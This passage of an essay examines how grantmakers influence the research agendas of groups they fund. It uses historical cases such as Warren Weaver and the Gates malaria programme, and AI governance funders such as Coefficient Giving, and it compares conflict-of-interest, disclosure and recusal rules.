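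Most of Weaver's grants paid about $6,700 a year for three years, each for a planned project. He drew up research schemes himself and looked for scientists to carry them out, much as Coefficient Giving's staff now look for founders. Kohler writes that Weaver could often discreetly influence a project of this size. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in endocrinology and nutrition, and six in genetics. One grant funded the chemist Harold Urey and a group of Columbia biologists to use heavy water in experiments on living things.

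Simon Flexner, head of the Rockefeller Institute for medical research, led an outside review of the programme in 1934 and made nearly the same objection that critics of AI funders make today. He thought such a plan would shut out some subjects and tempt scientists into others to get grants. He suspected that officers "captivated by their own notions" had imposed them on laboratories, and that some projects had won support because they fitted the scheme. Flexner was hardly neutral, since he let the scientists at his own institute choose their own problems.

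Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who defended the programme, accepted part of the criticism. If a foundation announced an interest in anthropology or astronomy, he wrote, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. His remedy was for the officers to use good judgement, and he left their power intact. But the trustees sometimes overruled Weaver. For example, they ended his grants for earth science and urged him to rename his programme.

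In 1936, Weaver assessed his own results and admitted that a considerable part of the money had paid for more research in his chosen fields without significantly changing its nature. But he believed that some projects, including work by Linus Pauling and Niels Bohr, "would not have occurred if this program had not been followed". His admission is more convincing than his claim of influence, because a grantmaker has an obvious interest in believing that his program made a difference.

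Kohler concludes that the programme changed the direction of several disciplines, especially biochemistry. Few recipients of its biochemistry grants were biochemists in the usual sense, and the discipline's older American leaders were conspicuously absent. Weaver funded chemists, physicists and physiologists, and by the late 1930s a new generation had learned to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, a machine that separates large molecules by spinning them. A field can therefore change a great deal even if most of its existing members keep their old views.

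The case can't show how much of this was due to Weaver. Reformers in genetics, embryology and other fields were already promoting physical and chemical methods, and Kohler had no comparable group of scientists who worked without a grantmaker like Weaver. The foundation's earlier grants were much larger and set no research topics. Weaver changed the kind of grant, the subject and the degree of involvement together, so comparing his grants with the earlier ones can't separate the effect of his involvement from the effect of reserving money for his subject.

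### Education reform and malaria

Large foundations differ in how closely they manage the groups they fund. For her book *Policy Patrons*, Megan Tompkins-Stange studied how the Gates, Broad, Kellogg and Ford foundations tried to influence US education policy. In HistPhil's *New Works in the Field / Philanthropy and Education* (2016), she describes drawing on observation, archives, and 60 interviews with foundation insiders, policy leaders and grantees. She compared whether the foundations managed grantees from the top down, whether they preferred elite or grassroots partners, how they chose problems, and what results they expected. In her account, Gates and Broad directed their grantees more tightly than Kellogg and Ford.

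These differences show that a rich funder does not have to control its grantees. The comparison cannot establish what control achieved, because the four foundations also differed in their goals and partners, and the book does not measure how grantees' agendas changed. Anonymity let people speak frankly but makes their accounts hard to check. According to *Policy Patrons*, a review of the book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Tompkins-Stange was reluctant to say whether the foundations' influence was a worrying intrusion into democracy.

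The best-known complaint about a dominant research funder came from Arata Kochi, the World Health Organization's malaria chief. In a memo that became public in February 2008, he warned that the Gates Foundation's money could have "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences" (McNeil 2008, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*). Kochi feared that the money would stifle the diversity of scientists' views. He wrote that many leading researchers were locked in a "cartel" in which each one's funding was linked to the others'.

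The Gates Foundation had spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research since 2000, according to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008). That is roughly $150 million a year, in a field where annual spending had averaged $84 million in the 1990s. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) adds that Kochi thought the quality of peer review was at risk, because scientists with linked funding had a reason to protect each other's work and it would be difficult to find a reviewer without a stake in the result.

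Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reported that the foundation rejected the argument. Kochi also had a stake in the dispute, because he feared that the foundation would take over his organisation's role in making policy. His memo is the testimony of one well-placed official, not a study, and it concerns the foundation's money more than its staff's contact with scientists.

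There is some sign that the Gates Foundation's stated goals affected which questions researchers worked on. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the worldwide eradication of malaria. According to *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*, KFF's summary of a newspaper report, the foundation then put much more emphasis on a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease, even though people who received it could still fall ill. It also sought a pill that would both cure the patient and block transmission. Both make more sense if the aim is eradication than if it is to protect the person being treated. The founders announced that aim in public, so a scientist could have followed it without ever speaking to a program officer.

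### RAND and the executive order on AI

Nobody seems to have done work like Myers's or Goldstein and Kearney's on AI governance. The closest academic study is a 2024 article in First Monday by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who examined how people in AI safety decide what counts as knowledge. They looked at the field's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that building the community and producing research reinforced each other, and that both drew on ideas from effective altruism. The article is a useful history of a field that has since grown a great deal, but it describes a shared background and does not compare groups before and after they got a grant or met a grantmaker.

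The most prominent dispute over a single grantee concerned RAND, which Jason Matheny has led since 2022. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. The order, signed that October, required developers of the most powerful models to report on them to the government. A RAND spokesperson confirmed that staff, including Jeff Alstott, had worked on the reporting requirements and other parts of the order, and said sharing expertise with policymakers was RAND's job.

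Shortly before the order came out, Matheny had told staff at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner. Politico reported that an employee at the meeting questioned whether RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy were compatible with its reputation for objective analysis. Matheny replied that it would be irresponsible for RAND to ignore possible catastrophes from AI when policymakers were asking about them.

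This is good evidence that a grantee affected policy and that some of its staff worried about how its funding looked, but much weaker evidence that the funder changed what RAND studied. Matheny had founded CSET, another Open Philanthropy grantee, and was interested in catastrophic risks long before RAND received these grants. His appointment could explain both the new research and the funder's willingness to pay for it. RAND also takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government, so it could have refused the grants far more easily than a small governance group.

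Still, $15 million pays for a lot of researchers, even at RAND. Matheny might have wanted this work but been unable to do nearly as much of it without Open Philanthropy. That would be an effect of money on the amount of research, like the one Weaver admitted to, and would not require private influence over the conclusions.

### Complaints of pressure and examples of dissent

The best-known first-person account of pressure on researchers comes from Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, criticised the dominant approach to studying human extinction as narrow and undemocratic. Cremer then wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, and that some colleagues had feared funders connected with effective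 altruism would refuse to support the two of them or their institutions.

Some readers replied that reviewers might have disliked the paper because they thought its arguments were poor. Both explanations could be true, and someone worried about a grant may more readily see faults in a paper that threatens it. Cremer described colleagues guessing how funders would react, not a funder making a threat, and the guess could have been wrong. The paper came out, but a less determined pair might have dropped it, and then nobody outside would have heard of the pressure.

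Levine's admission that grantees sometimes took up ideas they thought were bad supports the same conclusion. Cremer and Kemp had reason to see pressure where there was none, but Open Philanthropy had no such reason, so the two accounts together are stronger evidence than either alone.

Public disagreement has not always ended a group's funding. In March 2025, Epoch AI's newsletter published an essay in which two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not from speeding up research. Many people who worried about catastrophe, including some who had worked at Open Philanthropy, put far more weight on automated research. Barnett, Erdil and a colleague soon angered many in AI safety by leaving to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Coefficient later recommended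 $68 million for Epoch.

This suggests that a group can publish unwelcome arguments and keep its main funder. But it is a weaker test than it looks, because the researchers had left before that renewal and Coefficient mainly values Epoch's data. A stronger test would be a group whose leaders opposed the funder's strategy, stayed in their jobs and depended on the same program officer for renewal.

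Some Horizon Institute fellows have dissented too, publishing essays that criticised apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposed overly burdensome regulation, according to the Washington Examiner. A source close to the institute told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls. Fellows usually spend only a year or two with the institute, so they risk less by disagreeing than the head of a grantee would.

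Open Philanthropy has even paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 it ran an essay contest for arguments that might change its staff's views on AI, and one of the top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The contest is to the funder's credit, but a prize is safer than a grant for both sides. The writers had been invited to disagree, and they had no staff whose salaries depended on the answer.

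Counting such cases cannot show how common pressure is, because people notice when a grantee criticises its funder but not when it quietly cuts a paragraph. Complaints, in turn, may overstate the pressure, since a group that lost its grant after criticising a funder may have lost it for doing poor work. The examples do show that a group can openly disagree with its funder without losing its funding.

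### How strong the case is for each role

The evidence is strongest for grantmakers who act as strategists. Weaver and ARPA-E's program directors chose problems, and scientists then worked on them with money that others would have spent differently. They probably changed their fields mainly by choosing people and ideas, and had much less need to change anyone's mind. The same should be true of AI governance, since Coefficient supplies most of the money and increasingly designs projects itself. Whether its projects make the field narrower depends on how much variety its staff want.

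The evidence that advisers change what groups study consists of testimony such as Levine's and surveys that measure pressure on grantees but not what they study. It is reasonable to believe that advice sometimes changes a group's agenda, but nobody can say by how much. There is even less evidence about board members. The study of New York nonprofits with major donors on their boards measured efficiency, and few public records show what Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board changed.

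No study measures whether staff moving between grantmakers and grantees changes what either side works on. ARPA-E would be a good place to look, because its program directors serve short terms, so new ones arrive regularly.

### The missing study

The most useful study would compare what groups worked on before and after a grantmaker joined their board or took over their grants, using similar groups with no such change as controls. Researchers would first identify the grantmaker's existing priorities from articles, memos and grants that predate the change. They could then score how closely each group's reports match those priorities, as Myers did with scientists and funding requests.

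Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new program officer who favours chip tracking takes over 12 groups. Over the next two years the share of their reports about chips rises from 20% to 38%. In 12 similar groups that keep their old officer, it rises from 20% to 30%, perhaps because a new export rule has made chips more interesting to everyone. The estimated effect of the new officer is

(38 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 8 percentage points.

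Without the comparison groups, an investigator would have attributed all 18 points to the officer. Both sets of groups would need grants of similar size with similar time left to run, so that differences in funding don't affect the estimate. The best cases would be those in which an officer left for personal reasons, because a funder that reassigns a group on purpose may already want it to change. A change of officer is also better evidence than a new board seat, because a group that invites a grantmaker onto its board may already have been moving towards that person's views.

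The main obstacle is the small number of groups. If the change in chip reports typically varies between groups by 15 points, then with 12 groups on each side the standard error of the estimate is 15 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 6 points. The true effect could then plausibly lie anywhere from −4 to 20 points. The study would need about 55 groups on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 8 points, probably more than any one AI governance funder could provide. Several funders would have to pool their records, or investigators would have to include neighbouring fields such as biosecurity.

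One suitable event is Caleb Watney taking charge of US AI policy at Coefficient in July 2026. Research groups take a year or more to finish most reports, so any effect he has on their topics would not show up until late 2027 or 2028. Coefficient's budget and the politics of AI are also changing quickly, so it is important to choose the comparison groups now, before anyone knows the results.

Even a clear effect would not show whether the new officer had persuaded the groups or the groups were guessing what the officer wanted. Interviews could help distinguish the two. In *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn asked 21 biomedical scientists what had prompted them to change their research, and someone with no grants to give could ask governance researchers the same question.

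Funders could also let outside researchers compare the first and final drafts of 100 proposals and count how often the research question changed and whether the change followed the investigator's comments. This study would miss the influence of anything applicants had guessed about the funder's preferences before writing the first draft. But it would need no comparison group and could begin immediately, because funders already hold the records.

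## What is disclosed, and which safeguards work

Funders hold most of the records that would show how their staff influence grantees, and they publish few of them. When a grantmaker has a personal tie to an applicant, both the colleagues who approve the grant and the people who later rely on the applicant's research may want to know. Disclosure inside the funder helps only the colleagues. A chief executive who knows that an investigator shares a house with an applicant can discount the investigator's recommendation, but an official who reads the resulting report doesn't know about the tie.

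### The end of public disclosures

Relationship disclosures are statements of the personal or professional ties between a grant investigator and a grantee. Open Philanthropy included them in its public grant write-ups until August 2017, five months after it listed Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI. It then stopped publishing them by default and removed most of the old ones, keeping a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand the case for a grant. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the organization had come to see some of the published statements as needlessly intruding on the private lives of staff and grantees.

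Privacy is a good reason to withhold intimate ties, since few people would want a foundation to announce whom they had dated. But board seats and former jobs are usually public already, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold them. Open Philanthropy could have kept publishing professional ties and dropped the intimate ones.

Before August 2017, readers could take a grant page that mentioned no ties as a sign that the investigator had no close connection to the grantee. Because of the change, they can no longer infer this. The OpenAI grant may therefore look more unusual than it was, because its disclosure is one of the few that remain.

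In a 2020 discussion of another fund's policy, one critic said that the lack of disclosure made them trust Open Philanthropy's work significantly less. The critic accepted that Open Philanthropy had less need to publish these details than a fund that raises money from many small donors, because it mainly advised a few people who could presumably see them privately. This defence is weaker now that Coefficient also directs other donors' money and its grantees advise governments. A large donor can ask about a grant investigator's friends before giving, but a congressional aide who reads a grantee's report is unlikely to know whom to ask.

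### What investigators tell Coefficient

Each grant investigator at Coefficient must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their grants, and update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, people who support the investigator financially, former employers, and professional mentors and mentees. Coefficient Giving says its legal team reviews the list and recommends what to do. The investigator may only have to disclose the conflict to the grant's other approvers, or Coefficient may bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the grant. The choice depends partly on how strong the conflict is and whether a suitable reviewer is available.

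Coefficient publishes a summary of its rules, but not these lists, the legal team's decisions or the number of recusals. A group therefore can't find out whether its investigator has a close friend at a rival organisation, and outsiders can't tell how often Coefficient takes investigators off cases. Coefficient could publish the number of recusals each year without revealing details of anyone's private life.

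In the 2025 version of the summary, Open Philanthropy described a "material conflicts" list that required investigators to take certain steps. In the current version, the legal team recommends measures, but the summary still mentions required steps, so the practice may be the same.

It is sensible to make the remedy depend on which reviewers are available, but this is a problem in a small field. A team with three specialists in a subject will struggle to find a fourth person to check one of them. Investigators are also most likely to have friends among the applicants in small fields, so the strictest remedies may be hardest to use where Coefficient most needs them.

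### How other funders' rules compare

Older foundations more often require permission before an employee gets involved with a grantee. The Mellon Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest and Disclosure Policy* (2023) requires program officers to get approval from the president and the chief legal officer before joining a grantee's board or otherwise taking a significant part in its operations. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) requires employees to get the president's permission before serving a grantee as a director, adviser or consultant. The MacArthur Foundation's *Paid Work Outside Foundation* ordinarily bars staff from paid outside work, including board seats, with current or past grantees.

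Hewlett also tells staff with a conflict not to use personal influence in favour of the grant, and to stay out of the decision except to answer questions from the people making it. The ban on influence does not apply to staff whose board service Hewlett has approved under separate guidelines. They may therefore be free to argue for the grantee inside the foundation, even though the rest of the policy would keep them out of the decision.

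The Gates Foundation had unusually detailed rules on board service in 2010. Its *Board Service Policy and Guidelines* allowed employees to sit on a grantee's board if the foundation was creating the organisation, gave it more than $20 million, or supplied over half of its funding in any year. An employee could not both manage a grant and sit on that grantee's board unless the chief executive agreed, which would generally happen only while the foundation was setting up a new organisation. Foundation staff could never hold a majority of the seats or a veto.

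The Long-Term Future Fund went into more detail about friendship than other funders of AI work. *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy that one of its managers posted in 2020, would not have required managers to disclose ordinary friendships. They would have had to disclose close friendships, defined as spending roughly four hours a month together one to one or in small groups, and joint projects with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work. Sharing a house would have required public disclosure but not recusal. A romantic relationship that was current or had ended within a year would have required recusal. It is unclear whether the fund adopted the draft. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces its replacement by a Transformative AI Fund.

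The table compares the rules. A dash marks a point that the funder's public description does not cover.

| Funder | Board service at grantees | Recusal | Public disclosure of ties | Recent job changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Discourages it, with exceptions | One of several possible remedies | Not by default | Investigators list former employers internally |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 drafts | Managers could not propose grants to groups on whose boards they sat | For close family and current or recent partners | For housemates and some past partners | Managers could not propose grants to employers from the past 12 months |
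| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | Recommenders with a conflict answer questions but cannot fund the group | – | – |
| Mellon Foundation, 2023 | Needs advance permission | In board decisions, people with a conflict leave before deliberation | No, the legal office keeps the record | Extra checks for 18 months if a former employee joins a grantee |
| Hewlett Foundation, 2020 | Needs advance permission | People with a conflict give information only on request | No, staff record it in internal papers | – |
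| Gates Foundation, 2008–2010 | Needs written approval | People with a conflict give up decision-making authority | No, but all staff can search a database | Recusal for six months after leaving a grantee, disclosure for 12 |

Longview and the OpenAI Foundation do not appear to have published comparable rules for their grantmakers. Longview's *Grantmaking* describes other checks, including a written case against every grant. The OpenAI Foundation announced one director's recusal in his government job, but this protects the government's decisions rather than the foundation's grants.

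Only the Long-Term Future Fund's draft would have routinely made personal ties public. The older foundations publish their rules in more detail than most AI funders do, but they keep individual cases just as private.

### Conflict rules and influence over grantees

Coefficient defines a conflict of interest as a clash between someone's private interests and their official responsibilities. Suppose a program officer with no friends at the data-centre group persuades it to study chips instead of buildings, because chips are a priority in the foundation's strategy. The officer is doing the job and has no private interest to disclose, and could fill in every form correctly without reporting that the group had changed its research to please its funder.

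These policies mainly protect a funder from its own staff and do much less to protect a grantee from the funder. Mellon's rule on taking part in a grantee's operations goes further than most because it could apply to someone who helps run a group without joining its board, but attending a few meetings might not count as significant participation.

The Gates Foundation came closest to naming the problem in a 2008 version of its conflict-of-interest policy, which warned staff on advisory boards not to use undue influence, for instance if a group defers to them "because you are its tie to substantial foundation grant funds". But the policy relied on employees to notice this deference, which a polite grantee may hide. The foundation's 2010 rules let a program officer sit on a grantee's advisory board while managing its grant, if the officer's manager agreed.

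### What tax filings show

US charities must file an annual return that anyone can read. A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one family or company, files Form 990-PF, which lists each grant's recipient, amount and purpose, as well as the foundation's directors, officers, donors and best-paid employees. Public charities, which include most research groups, file Form 990. They list their directors and most of their larger grants, but the public version normally omits donors' names.

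On Form 990, a charity also states whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy and whether it requires directors to disclose their interests each year. It does not have to list what they disclosed, apart from certain loans, grants and business deals with insiders. OpenAI's *2024 IRS990* reports spending of about $7.7 million on a group of charitable programmes, $7.6 million of it on grants, and mentions support for AI safety and alignment research. Such a return shows where money went, but not whether anyone at OpenAI suggested the research questions.

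For years, OpenAI said in its tax returns that anyone could inspect its conflict-of-interest rules. When WIRED asked for them, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*. A promise to show documents on request is a much weaker safeguard than publishing them, because the organisation can withdraw the promise when someone asks to see them.

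The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity despite its name, and in January 2026 it shared all but one of its board members with the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). As a public charity, it files Form 990 and is not subject to the strict self-dealing rules for private foundations. It is subject to a looser rule that penalises insiders who receive more from the charity than they give in return.

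Self-dealing means a transaction between a private foundation and an insider, such as a sale, lease or loan. Insiders include directors, officers, major donors and their families, and companies in which they own about a third or more. The law bans most of these transactions even if the foundation benefits, so a director may not sell it an office at half price. An insider who breaks the rule must undo the deal and pay a penalty tax, which starts at 10% of the amount involved for each year. The foundation may still pay insiders reasonable fees for necessary professional work.

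The ban also covers less obvious benefits. In one of Mellon's examples, a foundation breaks the rule by giving a university money that a trustee had personally promised. But other charities do not count as insiders, so a grant to a charity is generally legal even if a program officer sits on its board. The rules don't cover advice, because no property or money changes hands. They are useful against theft and favours, but a program officer could redirect a grantee's whole research agenda without breaking them.

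Many funders also employ staff through a limited liability company (LLC), which normally files no charity return. The LLC's spending usually appears in a charity's return if that charity is the only owner, but there may be no public return if private individuals own the LLC. A funder that uses an LLC can still have good rules. The Margaret A. Cargill Foundation and its sister foundation, for example, apply their shared conflict policy to the people they employ through one.

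Open Philanthropy was an LLC when it became independent in 2017. Good Ventures has no staff, so its tax return could show that a grant went to GovAI but not who had investigated it. A reader checking whether the investigator had once worked at GovAI would have had to find the name elsewhere.

### What authors state about their funders

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, tells authors to name the sponsor and describe its role in designing the study, collecting and interpreting the data, writing the report and deciding whether to submit it. If the sponsor had no such role, they should say so. These rules exist largely because drug companies have an interest in the results, but most of the categories would also suit a foundation that designs a project.

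The American Economic Association requires authors to disclose significant financial support from interested parties, relevant board positions, and whether anyone else had the right to review the paper before its release. The last requirement would miss most grantmakers, because an officer who comments on a draft the group sent has no right to review it, even if the group would be afraid not to send it.

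AI governance groups often publish reports on their own websites, where no journal editor can require disclosure statements. Think tanks commonly name their donors and declare that donors do not control their conclusions. Transparify, a project that assessed transparency, rated think tanks on whether they disclosed who funded them and how much money they received. A group could earn the top rating without mentioning that a funder's employee had proposed the subject of a report.

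The data-centre researchers could say in a report on chips, for example, that Coefficient Giving paid for the work, that one of its grantmakers suggested studying chips instead of buildings, and that the same person read a draft but had no power to change it. This statement would take a few minutes to write, and readers could decide whether the grantmaker's involvement mattered. The group might worry about looking less independent than rivals that have had similar conversations and not disclosed them. Funders could solve this by asking all their grantees for the same statement.

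### An adviser at the strategy meetings

Suppose the data-centre group is a US charity that received its $600,000 in January 2026, and that its grantmaker attends a strategy meeting every three months. The grantmaker is not a director or a member of any advisory board. By the end of the two years, the grantmaker has attended eight meetings, and an outsider wants to know what effect they had.

The grant itself is probably easy to find. Coefficient Giving's *Privacy Policy* (2026) explains that the funder publishes many grants in its databases but leaves some out where publication could put people at risk. If a private foundation supplied the money, it must report the payment on its 2026 return, which is due in May 2027, or in November 2027 with an extension. By then the group will have spent nearly all of the grant. The group's own return lists its directors, so it does not name the grantmaker,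 who is not a director.

Everything else depends on what people choose to disclose. A report might thank the grantmaker for comments, or a researcher might mention the meetings in an interview. Residents of some places, including Britain and the European Union, can ask Coefficient for the personal information it holds about them. Exceptions apply, and a researcher who asked would learn at most what Coefficient had recorded about her, not what the grantmaker had told her colleagues.

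Even Coefficient's legal team might not hear about the meetings, because attending them is ordinary work and a grantmaker with no friend or former employer at the group may have nothing to put on the list. An outsider could confirm the grant within minutes but might never learn that the grantmaker attended the meetings, let alone whether the agenda changed afterwards. The minutes would be the best evidence, but the group has no duty to publish them.

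### When disclosure makes advice worse

Experiments on other kinds of advice suggest that disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could study the jars more closely before suggesting a value.

Some advisers earned more when the estimators were accurate. Others earned more when the estimators guessed high, which gave those advisers a reason to exaggerate. The estimators knew about this incentive in one version but not in another.

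| Advisers' incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led the advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4.00. The estimators became more suspicious, and the gap between the advice and their guesses grew from $3.35 to $6.02. But this extra discount of $2.67 did not cancel the extra exaggeration, so their guesses ended up $1.33 higher than without disclosure. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned.

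The nearest equivalent at a foundation is an investigator who tells the chief executive, "I should mention that she's a friend", and then argues harder for the grant. The chief executive knows to discount the recommendation but can't tell by how much, so asking a second investigator would be safer than guessing.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that learning about an adviser's conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow the advice, even though they trust it less. In six experiments, people chose between options after hearing from an adviser who could gain if they chose the worse one. When they knew about the adviser's interest, they felt pressure to help the adviser get the reward and did not want to seem to be accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

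This resembles a grantee's position more closely than the coin experiment does. A group already knows that its program officer controls money, so disclosing that adds little. If the officer also says that a chip project would help their own standing at the foundation, the group may trust the suggestion less but find it harder to refuse.

The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser disclosed the interest, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. A grantee could easily copy two of these conditions by never answering an officer's suggestion in the same meeting and by discussing it after the officer has left.

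Later experiments limit these findings. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) stated their result in their title, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and found that those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. This benefit matters for foundations because a program officer can decline a board seat much more easily than undo a friendship. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers had a strong professional norm of putting clients first.

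Disclosure sometimes changes how readers judge research. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed descriptions of invented drug trials to 269 American doctors, who had less confidence in trials described as funded by a drug company, even well-designed ones. But John and colleagues (2019) found that telling a medical journal's reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest did not significantly change their ratings, across 3,041 reviews of 1,480 manuscripts. These expert reviewers may have believed they could judge the work on its merits, and the people who approve a foundation's grants could easily believe the same of themselves.

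All of these studies come from outside philanthropy, and the coin experiment used students playing for small sums. An investigator has a strong reason not to exaggerate to a chief executive, because the two may have to work together for another five years. The experiments are still good evidence that disclosure should lead to a further check rather than replace one.

### Recusal and the loss of expertise

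Recusal removes a biased judge who may also know the most about the applicant. In *Request for Feedback*, the manager who posted the Long-Term Future Fund's draft used this to defend its light rules. The manager explained that usually only one or two members of the part-time team understood a given project well enough to judge it, and that they were also the most likely to have a conflict. The team could spend no more than about an hour on each grant. If those members withdrew, the others would either drop a good project or take their word for it, which would hide the bias without removing it.

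The manager also feared that recusal would punish groups for working closely with grantmakers. The manager believed that Open Philanthropy staff had worked on projects that grew into CSET, and assumed that those staff still took part in the grant decisions because they knew the most. The manager was guessing about Open Philanthropy's practice, but the example shows how strict recusal could conflict with active grantmaking.

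One critic thought that close friendship or active collaboration should always lead to recusal. Another saw little downside to recusal, because a recused person can still pass on information and the others must then investigate for themselves. Recusal might also make friendships easier, because people wouldn't have to wonder whether a friend was judging their application. The manager proposed giving a conflicted vote less weight and collecting more outside references. This keeps the expert's knowledge, but somebody still has to decide how much to discount a friend's vote, much as the estimators had to decide how much to discount the advice.

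A foundation that pays for full-time specialists has less excuse for weak recusal than part-time volunteers do. Coefficient could require an investigator with a conflict of interest to write down the relevant facts, including unfavorable ones, before a colleague takes over. The colleague would be slower and might miss something, but Coefficient would have a record of what each of them contributed.

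A foundation could also have one person advise a grantee and another decide whether to renew its grant, even if neither has a personal conflict. The grantee could then reject the adviser's suggestions with less fear of losing funding, and might admit its problems earlier. The Gates Foundation did something similar when it barred most employees from managing a grant while sitting on that grantee's board.

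Having different people advise grantees and decide on their grants takes more staff, which Coefficient is already short of. It also works only if the adviser doesn't share what they hear with the decision-maker. A foundation might reasonably object that this would force it to renew grants without using its best information. The foundation could try the arrangement first with grantees that get more than half of their money from it, since they find it hardest to refuse its advice.

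### Observers and outside reviewers

A board observer avoids a director's conflicting legal duties, as Coefficient recognises in its advice to staff, but the funder is still present at board meetings. The Gates Foundation suggested alternatives that would put more distance between the funder and the board. An independent expert could take the board seat in place of an employee, or several funders could meet as a separate advisory group. The expert would still owe the seat to the funder, and funders who all wanted the same thing could put even more pressure on a small group by meeting together. Receiving the board's papers would give the funder much of the information without an employee present, though the group may write them less frankly if it knows the funder will read them.

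Outside reviewers can check an investigator's judgement without joining the grantee. In 2026 the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process created a panel of organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that members reviewed 30 to 35 proposed grants and gave a non-binding positive or negative opinion on each, or abstained. The company had at first told the fund's recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants, and its chief executive took responsibility for the mistake.

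The panel brings in people who know the work and can spot dangers that a funder might miss. But some of them may compete with the applicants for staff and money, and they have received or may want money from the same fund. Four members agreed to be named and five did not. The fund usually tells its recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative, but shows individual answers only to its staff and funders. This lets members criticise a powerful group freely, but a rejected applicant can't find out whether a rival contributed to the rejection.

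Longview uses a less demanding check. At least two staff members must regard a grant as exceptional before Longview recommends it, and it gives donors the best case against the grant as well as the case for it. Longview also makes numerical predictions it can check later. The staff members work together and may share friends and opinions, which weakens the check. A donor would learn more if someone who opposed the grant wrote the case against it.

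### Scoring rubrics

A scoring rubric sets the criteria for a grant, and the weight of each, before anyone reads the proposals. This makes it harder to excuse a weak budget because a friend wrote it, and it leaves a record that a colleague can check. Coefficient's investigators could score renewals this way without publishing the results.

Reviewers' scores are less objective than they look. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 medical research proposals and found essentially no agreement between reviewers of the same proposal. Funding strictly by score would also stop grantmakers from backing unusual projects. At ARPA-E, the proposals that directors funded despite low scores did about as well as the rest.

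A rubric can also give a funder's priorities more influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fit with the funder's strategy counts for 40% of the score and quality for 60%. An inspection study that scores 9 for quality and 4 for fit gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.0. A chip study that scores 7 for quality and 9 for fit gets 7.8 and wins. Even if every reviewer applied this rubric fairly, the researchers would still learn to propose chip studies. Publishing the weights would at least let them see the trade-off without guessing it from a conversation. A rubric therefore protects reasonably well against favouritism but does little to protect a group's independence.

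### Several funders

A group with several funders has less reason to follow any one of them, especially if the funders judge its work independently. Suppose three funders each have a 40% chance of refusing to renew, and any one of them could keep the group going. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If all three rely on the same evaluator, it is still 40%.

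Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform, brings together several donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. According to *Closing the LTFF*, evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. Funders who like the same project split the cost. The platform expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round. A group that fails to convince one evaluator has a real chance with another if the funders follow different evaluators. But if they all follow the same two or three well-known people, the platform could concentrate influence despite having many donors.

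The platform also involved a conflict of interest. The Long-Term Future Fund decided to send up to three-quarters of its remaining money mainly through Lightcone Commons, which one of the fund's managers, Oliver Habryka, had started. To avoid the appearance of a conflict, the platform waived its 3% fee and a further 2% fee for evaluators, or $50,000 on every $1 million. The fund announced the arrangement publicly, so donors could judge it. The waiver removed the most obvious financial benefit, but the money still helps a colleague's new platform grow.

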